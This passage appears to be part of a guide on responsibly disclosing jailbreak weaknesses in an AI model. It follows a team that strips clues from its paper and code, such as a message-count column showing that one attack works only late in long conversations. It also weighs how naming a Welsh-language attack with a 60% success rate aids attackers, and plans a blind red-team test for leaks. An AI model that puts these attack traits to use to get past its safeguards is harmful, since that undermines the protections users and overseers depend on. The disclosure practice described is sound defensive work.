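| Harmful outputs | Six examples | None, but two experts' ratings of a random sample |
| Logs | Full conversations | One row per attempt, with the date, model version and result |

The team nearly reveals weakness C by accident, because the draft log has a column for the number of messages in each conversation. Anyone who sorts by that column will notice that the attacks on weakness C succeed only near the end of long conversations. The team removes the column, along with a chart of success rates by conversation length and a file in the code called "long_chat".

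If the Welsh weakness had still been unfixed, the team might have written "a European minority language" instead of naming Welsh, but that would have protected very little. The attack worked 60% of the time, so three tries in Welsh would have a 94% chance of at least one success. An attacker could try 50 languages three times each with 150 messages. Leaving out any mention of language would have been safer.

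Before publishing, the team gives the redacted paper and code to a colleague who knows nothing about the project. The colleague spends up to three days looking for weakness C in the team's private copy of the assistant, with help from a language model. A second colleague does the same without the paper. If the first succeeds in two hours and the second finds nothing in three days, the team has probably left a clue in the paper. A test with two people isn't precise, but the first colleague can explain which detail revealed the weakness.
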